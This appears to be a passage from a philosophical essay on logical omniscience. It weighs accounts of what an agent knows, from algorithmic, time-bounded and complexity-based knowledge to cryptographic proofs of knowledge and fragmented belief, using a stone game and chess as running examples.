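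Another of Fagin and Halpern's logics comes closer to an explanation by giving an agent several frames of mind, each with its own beliefs, which the agent may never combine. The monkey from Dietterich's puzzle could know in one frame of mind that standing on a chair lets it reach higher, and in another that the bananas are too high to reach from the floor. The plan to use the chair would then be implicit in what the monkey knows, because it follows from the two frames together, but the monkey would not get the bananas unless it combined them.

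### Beliefs and dispositions to believe

The American philosopher Robert Audi drew a similar distinction in a 1994 paper, *Dispositional Beliefs and Dispositions to Believe*. Suppose a woman knows that her mother was born on 3 May. Audi calls this a dispositional belief, one she already holds and can retrieve from memory. If you ask her whether her mother's birthday falls within a week of Christmas, she will say no at once, though she has probably never considered it. Until you asked, she had only a disposition to believe it doesn't, meaning that she was ready to form the belief but hadn't yet done so.

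The player who has memorised the results for all 21 piles has a dispositional belief that taking one stone from 21 wins. The player with the rule has a dispositional belief that she should leave a multiple of four, but only a disposition to believe that she should take one stone. She might still answer first if the other player is slow to remember the table. Audi's distinction depends on whether the belief already exists, and a quick answer can come from either a dispositional belief or a disposition to believe.

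This view fits the weaker closure principle that many epistemologists defend. Timothy Williamson argues in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000) that someone who knows the premises, competently deduces the conclusion and believes it as a result in general comes to know it through the deduction. John Hawthorne, in *Knowledge and Lotteries* (2004), adds that the person must know the premises throughout.

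The word "competently" excludes a player who thinks the way to win is to leave a multiple of ten. With 21 stones, she takes one and leaves 20, which is the right move. Her belief that it wins follows from rules she knows, but she reached it by luck. With 13 stones, she would take three and leave ten, and her opponent could then win by taking two. Hawthorne's addition covers a player who knows the rules when she starts her calculation, but halfway through hears from a usually reliable friend that players may also take four stones. The friend is wrong, but if the player now has good reason to doubt the rules, finishing the calculation won't give her knowledge of the result.

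Neither philosopher's principle implies that someone knows a conclusion she hasn't deduced, and even carrying out a long deduction may not give her knowledge. A person with a one per cent chance of making a mistake at each step has only about a 37 per cent chance of completing a hundred steps without one, so she would be wise to check her answer before claiming to know it.

### Zebras in overcoats

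The view has trouble with beliefs that are too trivial for anyone to store. Dennett (1981), in *Brainstorms*, gives the example that zebras don't wear overcoats in the wild. Nearly everyone agrees as soon as they hear it, and most would say they had believed it for years. Yet hardly anyone had thought about it before, and it seems unlikely that we store separate facts about zebras and overcoats, zebras and hats, and zebras and reading glasses.

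Audi's distinction between believing something and being disposed to believe it allows a defender of the view to reply that we did not believe the fact about zebras before we heard the example. We were disposed to believe it, and we formed the belief so easily that it felt like remembering. This reply implies that a person learns something about zebras from the example, and something else when the conversation turns to hats. Most people would find this strange, but it may be tolerable, since a defender can add that such facts are hardly worth learning.

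The harder problem is to say which beliefs we had already formed. A man asked his age may remember the number, subtract his year of birth from the current year, or remember last year's answer and add one. He may not know which he did. If he can't tell whether he retrieved his age or worked it out, it's strange for whether he knew it a moment earlier to depend on that.

Another reply is that we store a small core of beliefs and can easily extend it. Someone might store the belief that wild animals don't wear clothes and infer from it that wild zebras don't. The philosopher Hartry Field suggested in *Mental Representation* (1978) that a person believes the things she stores together with their obvious consequences. This explains how she can believe the fact about zebras without storing it, and it doesn't imply that anyone who knows the rules of chess also knows its solution. But it doesn't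 specify which consequences count as obvious, or to whom.

We also have to decide whether obvious consequences of obvious consequences count as beliefs. Backward induction fills in the whole table for the stone game in 21 steps, each obvious from the ones before. If every obvious consequence of a belief is also a belief, the beginner believed the whole table as soon as she understood the rules. The labelling procedure for chess also consists of easy steps, so she would believe the result of chess too.

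Field's suggestion avoids this if only stored beliefs count as starting points and each consequence has to be obvious directly from them. But people follow short chains of reasoning without effort, and it would be arbitrary to credit them with knowing what follows in one step but never what follows in two. A defender could allow a few steps, or a few seconds of reasoning. She would then be counting as knowledge answers that the agent has neither stored nor concluded, and would have replaced the strict view with a limit on how much work an answer may take.

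A third reply is that belief doesn't require storage. Some philosophers hold that to believe something is to be disposed to act, speak and feel as if it were true. You would be astonished to meet a zebra in an overcoat, so on this view you believe that zebras don't wear them. Few chess players would be astonished if a computer proved that the game is a draw, but many expect that result without knowing it. So the dispositions may show what someone believes, but we still have to ask whether she has good enough grounds to know it. We also have to decide which dispositions matter, since the searcher in the stone game is also disposed to say "take one" if we let her finish searching.

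Dennett has a more difficult example in the same book. The designer of a chess program once criticised a rival's program by saying that it thought it should get its queen out early. This was useful to know before playing against it. But no line of the program stated this, and the program had never concluded it. The habit resulted from many other parts of the program working together. Appealing to a core of stored beliefs doesn't help, because the advice didn't obviously follow from any beliefs the program had stored. Someone who counts only explicit answers has to treat the designer's remark as a convenient description of how the program played. That seems acceptable, but it means an accurate account of what a player will do can go well beyond what the player explicitly knows.

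### A machine that looks everything up

The philosopher Ned Block devised an example in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) to test a different idea, but it also tests whether storing an answer is enough for knowing it. He imagined a machine that can hold a typed conversation for up to an hour. A person can type only so many characters in that time, so the number of possible conversations is finite. Programmers write down every conversation in which the machine's side is sensible. When you type your first sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one and sends you the reply it contains. Each time you type again, it does the same with the conversations that begin with everything typed so far.

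Nobody could build Block's machine. Just 20 words, each chosen from a vocabulary of a thousand, can form 10^60 different sequences, which is more than the number of positions in chess. Block accepted that the machine was impossible to build, but he was arguing against the proposal that intelligence is just the capacity to give sensible replies in conversation, and a machine can be a counterexample to that definition even if it will never exist.

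Block thought the machine would have about as much intelligence as a toaster. It would give sensible replies to anything you typed, but only by finding replies its programmers had already composed, so they would have done all the thinking. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on how the agent produces it. He objected to this particular method, but didn't require a machine to think as people do.

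It doesn't immediately follow that the machine knows nothing, because people know many things that somebody else worked out. A child who learns from a reliable teacher that a player facing 20 stones will lose against good play knows this, even if she couldn't prove it. Similarly, most people who know the date of the Battle of Hastings were told it or read it, and did not derive it themselves.

A better reason to deny that Block's machine knows the answers in its table is that the programmers chose replies because they were sensible, and sensible replies needn't be true or consistent with one another. Asked where it grew up, the machine might answer "Leeds" in one conversation and "Perth" in another. Both answers are in the table, but it would be odd to say that the machine believes either.

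Suppose instead that a device holds only the 21 correct results of the stone game. It reads the number of stones and displays the winning move, if there is one. Its entries are all true and consistent. But the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes beliefs as fixed points in deliberation, which people treat as true in any reasoning where they are relevant. The device never uses its entries this way, because it only displays them, as when it shows "take one" for a pile of 21.

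The woman who has memorised the table has stored the same entries as the device, but she can work out much more from them. If her opponent faces 20 stones, she can conclude that he will lose against good play, and then bet on the game or advise him to ask for a different pile. If someone changes how many stones players may take, she can see that her table no longer applies, while the device will go on displaying the old moves. If she also has good reason to trust the table, most people would agree that she knows the facts it records.

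## The view that an agent knows what it can work out at a bounded cost

An obvious compromise between counting only explicit answers and accepting closure is to say that an agent knows any answer it can reach with little enough effort. A man then knows his age whether he remembers it or subtracts his year of birth from the current year, nearly everyone knows that zebras don't wear overcoats, and nobody knows whether White can force a win at chess. Someone who counts only explicit answers may have to say that the man didn't know his age until he did the subtraction, and someone who accepts closure has to say that he also knows whether White can force a win. Anyone who defends the compromise has to say whose method of working things out counts, how to measure the effort it takes, and how much is too much.

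### Answering "Yes", "No" or "?"

In *Algorithmic Knowledge* (1994), Halpern, Moses and Vardi start from the model of distributed systems in which an agent's local state is everything it holds at a given moment. They divide this state into two parts. The *local data* record what the agent has observed, and the *local algorithm* is the method it uses to answer questions. The algorithm takes a statement and the local data and returns "Yes", "No" or "?". An agent has *algorithmic knowledge* of a statement if its algorithm returns "Yes". If A is the algorithm, ℓ the data and φ the statement, then

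Xφ ↔ A(φ, ℓ) = "Yes"

"No" means the agent doesn't know that the statement is true, which is different from knowing that it is false. "?" means the agent can't work out whether it knows.

The algorithm has to be part of the agent's state, because the mere existence of a suitable algorithm doesn't give the agent knowledge. If one program always prints "Yes" and another always prints "No", one of them correctly answers whether White can force a win. Anybody can run both, but that doesn't help someone who can't tell which to trust. Halpern and colleagues say that part of having an algorithm is knowing when to use it.

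Under the definition so far, an agent can "know" something false, because an algorithm can return "Yes" to a false statement. Halpern and colleagues accept that their definition describes a kind of belief. They call an algorithm *sound* if its "Yes" and "No" answers are always correct. "Yes" is correct if the agent knows the statement in Hintikka's sense, meaning that it is true in every world the agent allows for, and "No" is correct if the agent doesn't know it in that sense. The stone player who leaves a multiple of ten has an unsound algorithm, even though it gives her the right move from 21 stones.

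An algorithm that always returns "?" is sound, because it never makes a mistake, but it is useless. Halpern and colleagues call an algorithm *complete* if it never returns "?". An agent whose algorithm is both sound and complete knows everything that follows from its data, as on the closure view. Between these extremes, an agent is more expert the less often it answers "?".

Konolige's two chess programs needed this third answer, "?". If one of them answered "No" to both "White can force a win" and "White cannot force a win", one answer would be wrong, because one of the statements follows from the rules and the program therefore knows it in Hintikka's sense. A sound program that can't finish the search has to answer "?" to both.

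Separating data from algorithm shows that an agent can be better informed by having more data or a better algorithm. A beginner at blackjack sees her own cards and the other exposed cards, and decides whether to draw by some simple rule. A card counter also remembers the cards from earlier rounds and has a better method for using them. If the counter told the beginner which cards had gone, they would have the same data, but the counter would still know more about whether to draw. Halpern and colleagues describe the distinction between data and algorithm as one between knowing that and knowing how. They admit that the boundary isn't always clear, since a secret key for decoding messages could count as data or as part of the decoding method.

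Fagin and Halpern's logic of awareness uses a list of the statements an agent is aware of, but leaves the list unexplained. A sound algorithm can also supply this list, if we count an agent as aware of a statement when its algorithm returns "Yes" or "No". Explicit knowledge is then the same in both logics.

Pucella's *Deductive Algorithmic Knowledge* points out that algorithmic knowledge has no interesting logical properties unless we specify what kind of algorithm the agent uses. Pucella studies agents that apply a fixed set of deduction rules to what they observe. In one example, an eavesdropper can decode a message if she has the right key, and can separate two joined messages, but cannot break a code. Suppose she intercepts a coded message, a coded copy of its key, and the key that opens that copy. She can get the message by applying her rules twice, first to decode the copied key and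 then to decode the message. If a program can apply the rules quickly, Pucella regards the resulting knowledge as feasible.

Some useful algorithms, such as an eavesdropper's program that guesses keys, make mistakes because they rely on chance. Halpern and Pucella's *Probabilistic Algorithmic Knowledge* treats a "Yes" from such a program as evidence. Suppose a program returns "Yes" for every number with some rare property, and for one per cent of the numbers without it. If one number in 10,000 has the property, only about one "Yes" in a hundred is correct, so a low error rate is not enough for a "Yes" to count as knowledge.

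### Knowledge within a stated time

Halpern and colleagues require only that the local algorithm finish within one round, with no limit in seconds. A round is whatever unit of activity is convenient for describing the system. If a round were long enough for a complete search, Konolige's programs could know the result of chess by the end of it.

In *On the Epistemic Foundations of Agent Theories*, Ho uses the formula KˣP to mean that an agent knows P within x units of time. If asked about P, the agent can reliably arrive at "yes" in at most x units, whether by deduction, looking P up or asking an expert. The agent must also be able to pick a method that works, so a chess player doesn't know a move just because one of a hundred methods she might try would find it in time.

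Both earlier views are special cases. Explicit knowledge is K⁰P, where the agent reaches P in no time. Ho says the agent knows P implicitly if it can reach P in some finite time, however long, and in this sense Konolige's programs do know the result of chess. Ho thought someone designing a program to act under time pressure needed the cases in between. He complained that logics of implicit knowledge described perfect reasoners who don't exist, while logics of explicit knowledge allowed for "complete idiots" who couldn't draw the simplest conclusions.

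His basic logic has an axiom for each of two ideas. An agent that can reach an answer in x units of time can also reach it if it has longer. And an agent that can reach both P and "P implies Q" can reach Q:

∃x KˣP ∧ ∃y Kʸ(P → Q) → ∃z KᶻQ

This resembles the K axiom, but the conclusion has its own time, z, which may be much longer than x or y. An agent may have P and "P implies Q" available immediately and still need an hour to work out Q.

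Ho uses complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require, to estimate z. An agent can check whether a conclusion follows from its premises in propositional logic by trying every combination of true and false for the basic statements. Ten basic statements allow 1,024 combinations, and 50 allow about 10^15. Another agent can estimate how much work this takes without solving the problem. A chess player might judge that her opponent can't find the refutation of her move in his last 30 seconds, even if she hasn't found it herself.

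### A pile of 1,000 stones

Suppose each of the three players of the stone game has a minute to make the first move from 21 stones. The table-holder and the rule-holder can both do this easily. If the searcher can play out one game a second in her head, she needs about 62 hours to play all 223,317 games. Under this limit she doesn't know the move, but a laptop using the same method does.

Now suppose there are 1,000 stones. This is a multiple of four, so the player to move loses against good play. The rule-holder sees this at once. The table-holder's list stops at 21, so if she only looks things up, her answer is "?". The searcher would have to go through about 2.8 × 10^264 games. Even a computer checking a billion billion games a second would need more than 10^246 seconds, and the universe is only about 4 × 10^17 seconds old, so the laptop can no longer work out the answer.

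The searcher would do better to start with the smallest pile and write down each result as she works it out. The table compares the four methods, counting each game, result, entry or division as one step.

| Method | Steps for 21 stones | Steps for 1,000 stones | Known within a million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play out every game | 223,317 | about 2.8 × 10^264 | 21 only |
| Write down the result for each pile | 21 | 1,000 | both |
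| Look up the list of 21 results | 1 | no entry | 21 only |
| Divide by four | 1 | 1 | both |

If the searcher starts writing down results, she receives no new information about the game, but she can now work out the result for 1,000 stones within the bound. People who accept a bound can therefore say she has learned something. They can say the same of LEX, the program that practised integration, because practice let it solve some problems that had previously taken longer than the limit allowed.

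### Large primes and prime factors

Complexity theorists mainly study how the number of steps grows as the questions get bigger. For questions about numbers, they usually measure size in digits. Writing down the result for each pile up to 1,000 stones takes 1,000 steps, but each extra digit multiplies the work by ten, and no computer could finish if the number of stones had 100 digits. The player with the rule would only have to look at the last two digits. Theorists call a method efficient if the number of steps grows no faster than a polynomial in the size n, such as n², and inefficient if it grows exponentially, as 2^n does.

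In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Aaronson (2011) argues that people already rely on this distinction when they talk about knowledge. The largest known prime at the time was 2^43112609 − 1, which would take about 30,000 pages to print. No mathematician would accept "the first prime larger than 2^43112609 − 1" as a larger known prime, even though the description picks out exactly one number, which is certainly prime, and a program that tests larger numbers one by one will eventually find it.

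Aaronson's explanation is that we have an efficient method for writing out the digits of 2^k − 1 for any k, but no method that anyone has proved to be efficient for finding the next prime after it. Harald Cramér conjectured that the gaps between neighbouring primes are always fairly small. Aaronson points out that if someone proved this, the next prime would, oddly, become "known" by his own criterion, even if nobody had worked out any of its digits.

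He takes another example from Stalnaker. Most people can confirm that 43 × 37 = 1,591, perhaps by squaring 40 and subtracting nine. Far fewer can quickly find the prime factors of 1,591. But "43 × 37 = 1,591" already gives the factors, so it is hard to say whether someone who can only confirm the product knows them.

Aaronson suggests looking at whole families of questions instead of single ones. The school method for multiplying two n-digit numbers takes about n² steps. The fastest known method for factoring an n-digit number takes roughly 2^(n^(1/3)) steps, which grows much faster. It is not strange for a person to have a fast method for multiplying but none for factoring, even if a particular problem of each kind involves the same numbers.

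On this account, knowing how may be more basic than knowing that. When you ask whether someone knows Spanish or the rules of bridge, you are asking whether she has a method for answering a large and perhaps unlimited range of questions, rather than whether she knows a list of facts. Aaronson would add that the method must work "in a reasonable amount of time".

An agent's know-how can also be closed in a way that its knowledge of facts can't be. Running one efficient method on the output of another is still efficient, because a polynomial of a polynomial is a polynomial. In 1965, Alan Cobham gave a short list of basic functions and ways of combining them that produces exactly the functions an efficient method can compute. An agent could know how to compute all of these functions and still not know how to play perfect chess on boards of every size, because theorists have proved that no efficient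 method for doing so exists.

Real chess, however, has a board of fixed size. Aaronson puts the work of playing it perfectly at around 10^60 steps, which is enormous but constant, so perfect play counts as efficient by the strict definition. He replies that growth rates are usually a good guide to what is feasible in practice, and that we can rely on them until we find an exception. This is a reasonable rule of thumb, but it means the theory doesn't by itself explain why Konolige's programs are ignorant.

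Another difficulty is that every question belongs to many families. Most people find it hard to tell whether a large number is composite, meaning that it has factors other than one and itself. But anyone who notices the zero at the end can tell that 432,150 is composite. Aaronson says that what matters is whether a person has a fast method for some family that includes the question, and recognises that the question belongs to it. This seems right, but we then have to say when somebody would recognise that the question belongs to such a family. Aaronson claims only to have shown how to handle the problem of logical omniscience when questions can grow without limit, not to have solved it.

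### How cryptographers get a secret out of a machine

Cryptographers need to say what a machine knows without looking inside it. For instance, a bank may want to check that a card contains a secret key without making the card reveal the key. Their definition of knowledge is easiest to follow in an example from the computer scientist Manuel Blum.

Take a large map of towns and roads. The secret is a tour, a route that visits every town exactly once and returns to the start. It is easy to check a tour, but nobody has a fast method that finds one on every map that has one. A machine called the *prover* has to convince another, the *verifier*, that it knows a tour. They go through the following steps many times:

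1. The prover makes a copy of the map in which random numbers replace the names of the towns. For each pair of numbers, it puts a slip of paper in a locked box, saying whether a road joins those two towns. (In practice, encryption does the work of the boxes.)
2. The verifier tosses a coin.
3. If the coin lands heads, the prover opens all the boxes and reveals which number stands for which town. The verifier checks that the copy matches the real map.
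4. If it lands tails, the prover opens only the boxes for the roads on its tour. The verifier checks that these roads form a single loop through all the numbers.

A prover without a tour can prepare for heads by copying the real map, or for tails by inventing a loop, but not for both. It therefore fails at least half the time, and its chance of passing 20 rounds is less than one in a million.

If a prover always passes and we can run it as often as we like, a program called an *extractor* can get the tour from it. The extractor runs the prover until the boxes are locked, then saves the prover's state. It sends "heads" and receives the list of which number stands for which town. It then restores the saved state, so that the boxes have the same contents as before, sends "tails" and receives the loop. Replacing the numbers in the loop with the names of the towns gives the tour.

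In general, a machine is said to know a secret if an efficient extractor can compute the secret by running the machine. Protocols that guarantee this are called *proofs of knowledge*. The prover counts as knowing the tour whether it keeps the tour in memory, scatters it through its code or recomputes it each time.

The definition also has to cover a prover that passes only some of the time. Mihir Bellare and Oded Goldreich's version allows the extractor a longer average running time when the prover succeeds less often. In *Strong Proofs of Knowledge*, Goldreich notes that this version depends on average running times and offers a more restrictive one in which every machine must run in strict polynomial time.

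The extractor's running time must be limited. With unlimited time, it could ignore the prover and find the tour by trying every route on the map, so even a brick would count as knowing the tour. Aaronson makes a similar point about an argument that a waterfall could count as playing chess, given suitable labels for the states of the water. To get a move from the waterfall, you would have to translate a chess position into a state of the water and then translate the result back into a move. He conjectures that the translation would do all the computation needed to choose the move, so you could play just as well without the waterfall.

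For the same reason, the definition is of little use for easy questions. A fast extractor can work out the first move from 21 stones on its own, so a brick also passes this test. To tell the stone players apart, we would need an extractor too weak to solve the game by itself.

### How to prove something without giving it away

Cryptographers use the same idea to decide whether a message conveys knowledge. Showing a verifier a tour of a map proves that one exists, but it also reveals the tour. In *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems*, Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1989) defined a *zero-knowledge* proof as one that conveys nothing except that the statement is true.

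Blum's proof has this property because the verifier could produce a similar record of the conversation alone. Suppose the verifier believes that the map has a tour but doesn't know one. Before filling the boxes, it guesses how the coin will land. If it guesses heads, it copies the real map, and if it guesses tails, it invents a loop. It then tosses the coin and starts again if the guess was wrong. On average, it needs about two attempts per round. If the encryption is secure, no efficient program can tell the resulting record from that of a real conversation. So whatever the verifier could compute quickly after talking to the prover, it could have computed quickly without the prover.

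The real conversation is still convincing, because a real prover has to fill the boxes before it finds out how the coin lands.

On the closure view, even a message that spells out a tour seems to give the verifier no knowledge, because the verifier has the map and the map already determines which routes are tours. Cryptographers say that the message does convey knowledge, because the verifier couldn't feasibly have found the tour. Similarly, you gain knowledge if somebody sends you the prime factors of a 600-digit number, but not if she sends you the product of two numbers you already have. Some measures of information include the same kind of limit on what the receiver can compute.

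Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson showed in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity* that this works for much more than maps. If secure encryption is possible, there is a zero-knowledge proof for any claim whose proof a computer can check efficiently. One such claim is that a theorem has a proof of no more than a million symbols. A mathematician could therefore convince her colleagues that the theorem is true without helping them to prove it. They would be much like someone who knows from Nash's argument about Hex that the first player can win, but not how.

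These definitions depend on assumptions about which problems are hard, and nobody has proved the important ones. If someone discovered a fast way to find tours, a message containing a tour would no longer convey knowledge to anyone who had the method. Ho's approach has the same weakness when a sender wants to be sure that an eavesdropper can't decode a message within a year. The sender needs to know the minimum time decoding could take, and Aaronson points out that theorists still can't prove even very plausible claims of this kind.

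### Everything that a Go program knows

In 2021, the AI researcher Daniel Filan challenged readers of an online forum to know everything that the best Go program knows about Go. He suggested KataGo, the best program then available to the public. He expected that anyone who tried would have to work out what it means for a program to know something, and much of the discussion was about this.

One reader asked whether a person who knew everything the program knew could play an even game against it. Filan imagined so, but noted that the program could do more computation than a person. The commenter ESRogs replied that a program with enough computation doesn't have to know anything at the start. ESRogs suggested that the best Go program might be one that trains a system like AlphaZero for a million years and then uses it to play. ESRogs would know more about Go than this program before its training,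 but less afterwards.

Filan said that the program might know different things at different times, that it knows whatever the trained system knows, and that it certainly knows the rules. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, disagreed. He suggested that knowing X means having a mental model that corresponds fairly well to reality, from which X can be "fairly easily extracted". By this standard, he said, the trained system knows a lot about Go, roughly as a dog knows a lot about running. The procedure that trains it may know almost nothing, just as the laws of physics produced human beings but don't know anything.

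Under Ngo's condition, a program that trains for a million years does not yet know what the trained system will know. That knowledge may follow from the program's instructions, but nobody can extract it easily until the training is over. A cryptographer who required an efficient extractor would reach the same conclusion.

Filan then asked about the rules of Go, which should be fairly easy to extract from the program that simulates games and decides who won during training. Ngo answered that the simulator is too simple to count as a mental model, and that without requiring a mental model, one could end up saying that rocks know the laws of physics. So even he didn't think that a system knows an answer just because it takes little computation to get. Halpern and colleagues require less, since on their definition a program knows the rules if it returns "Yes" when asked whether a legal move is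 legal.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano suggested a less demanding version of Filan's challenge, in which you need only something that can answer any question about what the program knows. For tables of chess endgames, you wouldn't have to memorise trillions of positions. He thought this version would be fairly straightforward for such tables, because the knowledge in them is just that one position is a win for White, another is a draw, and so on.

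### Where to put the limit

Any particular limit seems arbitrary. If it is a minute, then a player who needs 59 seconds knows the move and a player who needs 61 doesn't. This may not be a serious problem, since we also call people tall without agreeing on a height. Deciding which resources belong to the agent is harder. Aaronson asks why a person should be allowed pencil and paper but not a computer. The searcher can't find the first move within a minute in her head, but she can with a laptop.

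Ho would avoid choosing a limit by reporting the time. The searcher knows the first move within 62 hours, the rule-holder knows it within a few seconds, and perhaps there is nothing more to say. This is accurate, but it leaves open whether the searcher knows the move. Aaronson's distinction between polynomial and exponential growth has the advantage of not changing when computers get faster, but it applies to families of questions and gives no limit for a single one, such as the first move from 21 stones. If we need a definite limit, we usually have to take it from the situation, as chess players take it from the clock.

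The same problem also arises here as with obvious consequences, because many short derivations add up to a long one. If an agent knows whatever it can derive within a minute from what it knows, then applying this rule repeatedly implies that it knows the result of perfectly played chess after all.

We can avoid this by counting all the computation the agent needs, starting from what it has already stored. If one premise takes 40 seconds to derive and another takes 30, an agent that derives them one after the other needs 70 seconds before it can start on the conclusion. It may therefore know each premise within a minute but not the conclusion. Defenders of closure will dislike this result, because the conclusion may be only one easy step away. But if the agent writes the premises down, it can retrieve them almost instantly next time and reach the conclusion within the limit. An agent can then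 extend its knowledge by working in stages, without receiving any new facts.

A limit on time alone also ignores memory. Looking up an entry can be very quick even in a huge table, so Block's conversation machine would meet almost any time limit. Aaronson therefore counts memory and program length as well as time. He notes that a similar table, covering every conversation of up to 10^20 bits, wouldn't fit in the observable universe. A table also can't replace a method for answering a whole family of questions, since any finite table eventually runs out of entries.

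An agent can often use less memory by taking more time, or the reverse. To save storage, Schaeffer's team didn't keep the whole proof behind its program that plays perfect checkers. When the program needs a missing part, it searches for about two minutes. It knows the right reply in such a position only if we allow it that much time.

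## The view that an answer can be known for one purpose and not for another

If you ask people for an English word that ends in "mt", many can't think of one. If you then suggest "dreamt", they agree at once, and some feel they already knew it. Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, use this puzzle to show that a person can have an answer in memory and still be unable to recall it.

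A time limit doesn't settle whether these people knew the answer, because they need about a second to confirm that "dreamt" ends in "mt" but might not come up with the word in ten minutes. Elga and Rayo compare this with using a phone book. In the early 1980s, computer hackers prized "reverse" phone books, which had the same listings as ordinary ones but sorted by number. A hacker could quickly find out who had a particular number with a reverse book, but might have to read hundreds of pages of an ordinary one.

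Some philosophers conclude that we can't say whether someone knows an answer until we say what she needs it for.

### Stalnaker on words and fragments

In *Inquiry* (1984), Robert Stalnaker tried to explain why people don't seem logically omniscient. He wanted to keep describing beliefs by the possible worlds they allow for. But mathematical truths hold in every possible world, so everyone would then believe all of them, even people who have no idea whether 1,591 is prime.

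Stalnaker first answered that these people are ignorant about language. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz gives an example in his 2026 blog post *Logical omniscience*. A man walking around in a T-shirt knows that it is warmer than 10 degrees Celsius, which is the same temperature as 50 degrees Fahrenheit. But he may still say that he doesn't know whether it is warmer than 50 degrees Fahrenheit, if he doesn't know what "degrees Fahrenheit" means.

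Similarly, someone who wonders whether 1,591 is prime may not know whether the sentence "1,591 is prime" expresses a truth. That depends on how people use the symbols, which they could have used differently, so she can allow for worlds where the sentence is true and worlds where it is false. The philosopher Zeynep Soysal still defends this idea. The University of Rochester's *Math is about words, actually* (2025) reports her view that pure mathematics conveys only linguistic information.

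Stalnaker saw that this wasn't enough. Suppose a student knows that every axiom sentence in a logic textbook is true, and that the rules of inference never lead from true sentences to a false one. It follows that every theorem sentence in the book is true. If her knowledge is closed under deduction, she knows that each one is true, however hard it is to prove.

He therefore also divided the mind into *fragments*. Each fragment is a set of possible worlds that guides a person's actions in some situations and not in others. David Lewis, another American philosopher, gave an example from his own time in Princeton. He used to think that Nassau Street ran roughly east-west, that the nearby railroad ran roughly north-south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He said that different parts of this inconsistent picture had guided him at different times, and that he had never used all of it at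 once.

Closure then holds within each fragment but not across fragments, much as the monkey with two frames of mind couldn't plan to use the chair until it combined the two. The student, too, may keep what she knows about the axioms and rules in separate fragments.

### Access tables

Elga and Rayo used the idea of fragments to describe what someone can do with her information. An *access table* has a row for each kind of situation in which a person might need to use what she knows, listing the information available to her in that situation. For instance, Jack can't remember the name of the person in apartment 23-H. But if you ask him how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he immediately replies that she is the person in 23-H. In his table, this fact is in the row for finding an apartment from a name but not in the row for finding a name from an apartment.

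The situations can also differ in how a person gives her answer. Elga and Rayo describe a patient with brain damage who can't say what angle a slot is cut at, or hold up a card at the same angle. But if you ask her to put the card into the slot, she turns it correctly as she reaches out.

They argue that a simple list of beliefs can't replace the table. Suppose a witness to a crime confidently picks bearded men out of line-ups, but helps a police artist draw a man without a beard. A second witness picks out men without beards, but helps the artist draw a bearded man. Each seems to believe both that the criminal had a beard and that he didn't, so their lists of beliefs would be the same. To predict what either witness will do, we need to know which belief they use for which task.

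Here is part of a table for a chess player in one position, where she can force checkmate by giving up her queen:

| What she has to do | Information that guides her | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| Name the best move within a minute | the rules and the position, but not that giving up the queen wins | picks a safe pawn move |
| Judge the queen move when someone shows it to her | that it forces checkmate | says that it wins |
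| Refute a bad rook move | that a bishop could take the rook | names the bishop's capture |

On this view, whether the player knows the winning move depends on the task. She knows it well enough to recognise it, but not well enough to find it in a minute. If she studies similar positions and can then find such moves herself, she has learned something, because she can now use the answer for a purpose it didn't serve before. Elga and Rayo doubt that she also gains new information. They would agree with defenders of closure on this point, but could still say that her state of mind has changed.

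The answer doesn't have to be stored in advance. Elga and Rayo borrow Rohit Parikh's comparison to a customer who wants a book quickly and doesn't care whether the seller has it in a warehouse or prints it on demand. The rule-holder in the stone game can therefore know her first move for the purpose of playing it, even if she divides 21 by four only when her turn comes. Konolige's chess programs have no row with the answer to whether White can force a win, unless we add one for situations with unlimited time.

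In everyday speech, we still say that Jack knows his neighbour's name or that he doesn't, without mentioning a task. Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, suggest that we can appropriately ascribe a set of beliefs to someone if it predicts roughly the same behaviour as her whole table. They don't automatically count the probabilities in a single row as beliefs. For example, the row for a person stuck on the "mt" puzzle gives a low probability to "dreamt" being an English word with that spelling, but it would be wrong to conclude that she is confident it isn't one.

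### Whether fragments avoid omniscience

People miss some consequences of what they believe, but they rarely miss the most obvious ones. Nobody who understands the words thinks that "it is sunny and windy" is more likely than "it is sunny". Elga and Rayo wanted a theory that requires people to respect obvious steps like this, but not every long proof. A single set of probabilities can't do this, because if the probability never falls at any one step of a proof, it can't fall between the beginning and the end.

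They solve this by spreading the obvious steps over the table, so that each step appears in some row but no row has to contain them all. Which steps a row contains depends on which sentences the person is attending to. They describe the German logician Gottlob Frege this way. He understood his own system but didn't see that it contained a contradiction until Bertrand Russell wrote to him about it. The step Russell pointed out was obvious once Frege attended to it.

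Bjerring and Tang (2023), in *Fragmentation, metalinguistic ignorance, and logical omniscience*, argue that Stalnaker's account and Elga and Rayo's account both still imply logical omniscience. They accept for the sake of argument that mathematical knowledge is about sentences and that minds have fragments. Suppose a person knows, within one fragment, that a few premises are true and that certain rules always lead from truth to truth. The first new line of a proof from those premises must be true in every world in the fragment, so she knows it there. Each later line follows from lines she already knows, so she also knows the conclusion, however long the proof is. Even two premises and the rules for "not" and "if" lead to conclusions that no ordinary person would recognise.

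A defender could say that no fragment contains the premises and the rules together. Bjerring and Tang reply that we could not then expect people to draw even simple conclusions. A person might know that Rome is hot, and that if Rome is hot it has many fountains, and still not conclude that it has many fountains.

Another possible defence is that she knows a rule in general but fails to recognise a particular step as a case of it, as often happens with complicated formulas. Bjerring and Tang answer that the person in their argument understands the sentences in question, so it isn't clear what would stop her from recognising the step.

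Elga and Rayo can also appeal to attention, since their rows contain only facts about how words like "and" and "not" work in the sentences a person is attending to. Bjerring and Tang object that someone attending to two sentences and to "both are true" would surely also notice a slightly longer combination of them. That seems right for the next combination or two but not for one a million symbols long, so the limits of attention can stop the chain somewhere.

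This view can't stop the chain if a row also contains the general rule, because the worlds in that row then settle every later step, whether or not the person attends to it. A first-year logic student can look at some axioms and correctly say that her rules always preserve truth. Elga and Rayo could give her a row that applies only while she answers that question. The row would contain every theorem, but she would have no occasion to use them because the question isn't about theorems. This avoids the false prediction that she can recognise every theorem, but it makes the row so narrow that it does little more than record one answer.

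The chess player in the table raises a similar problem. She uses both the rules and the position during her minute of thought, so both belong in that row. But if the row is a set of possible worlds, it can't include the rules and the position without also including the winning move, which follows from them.

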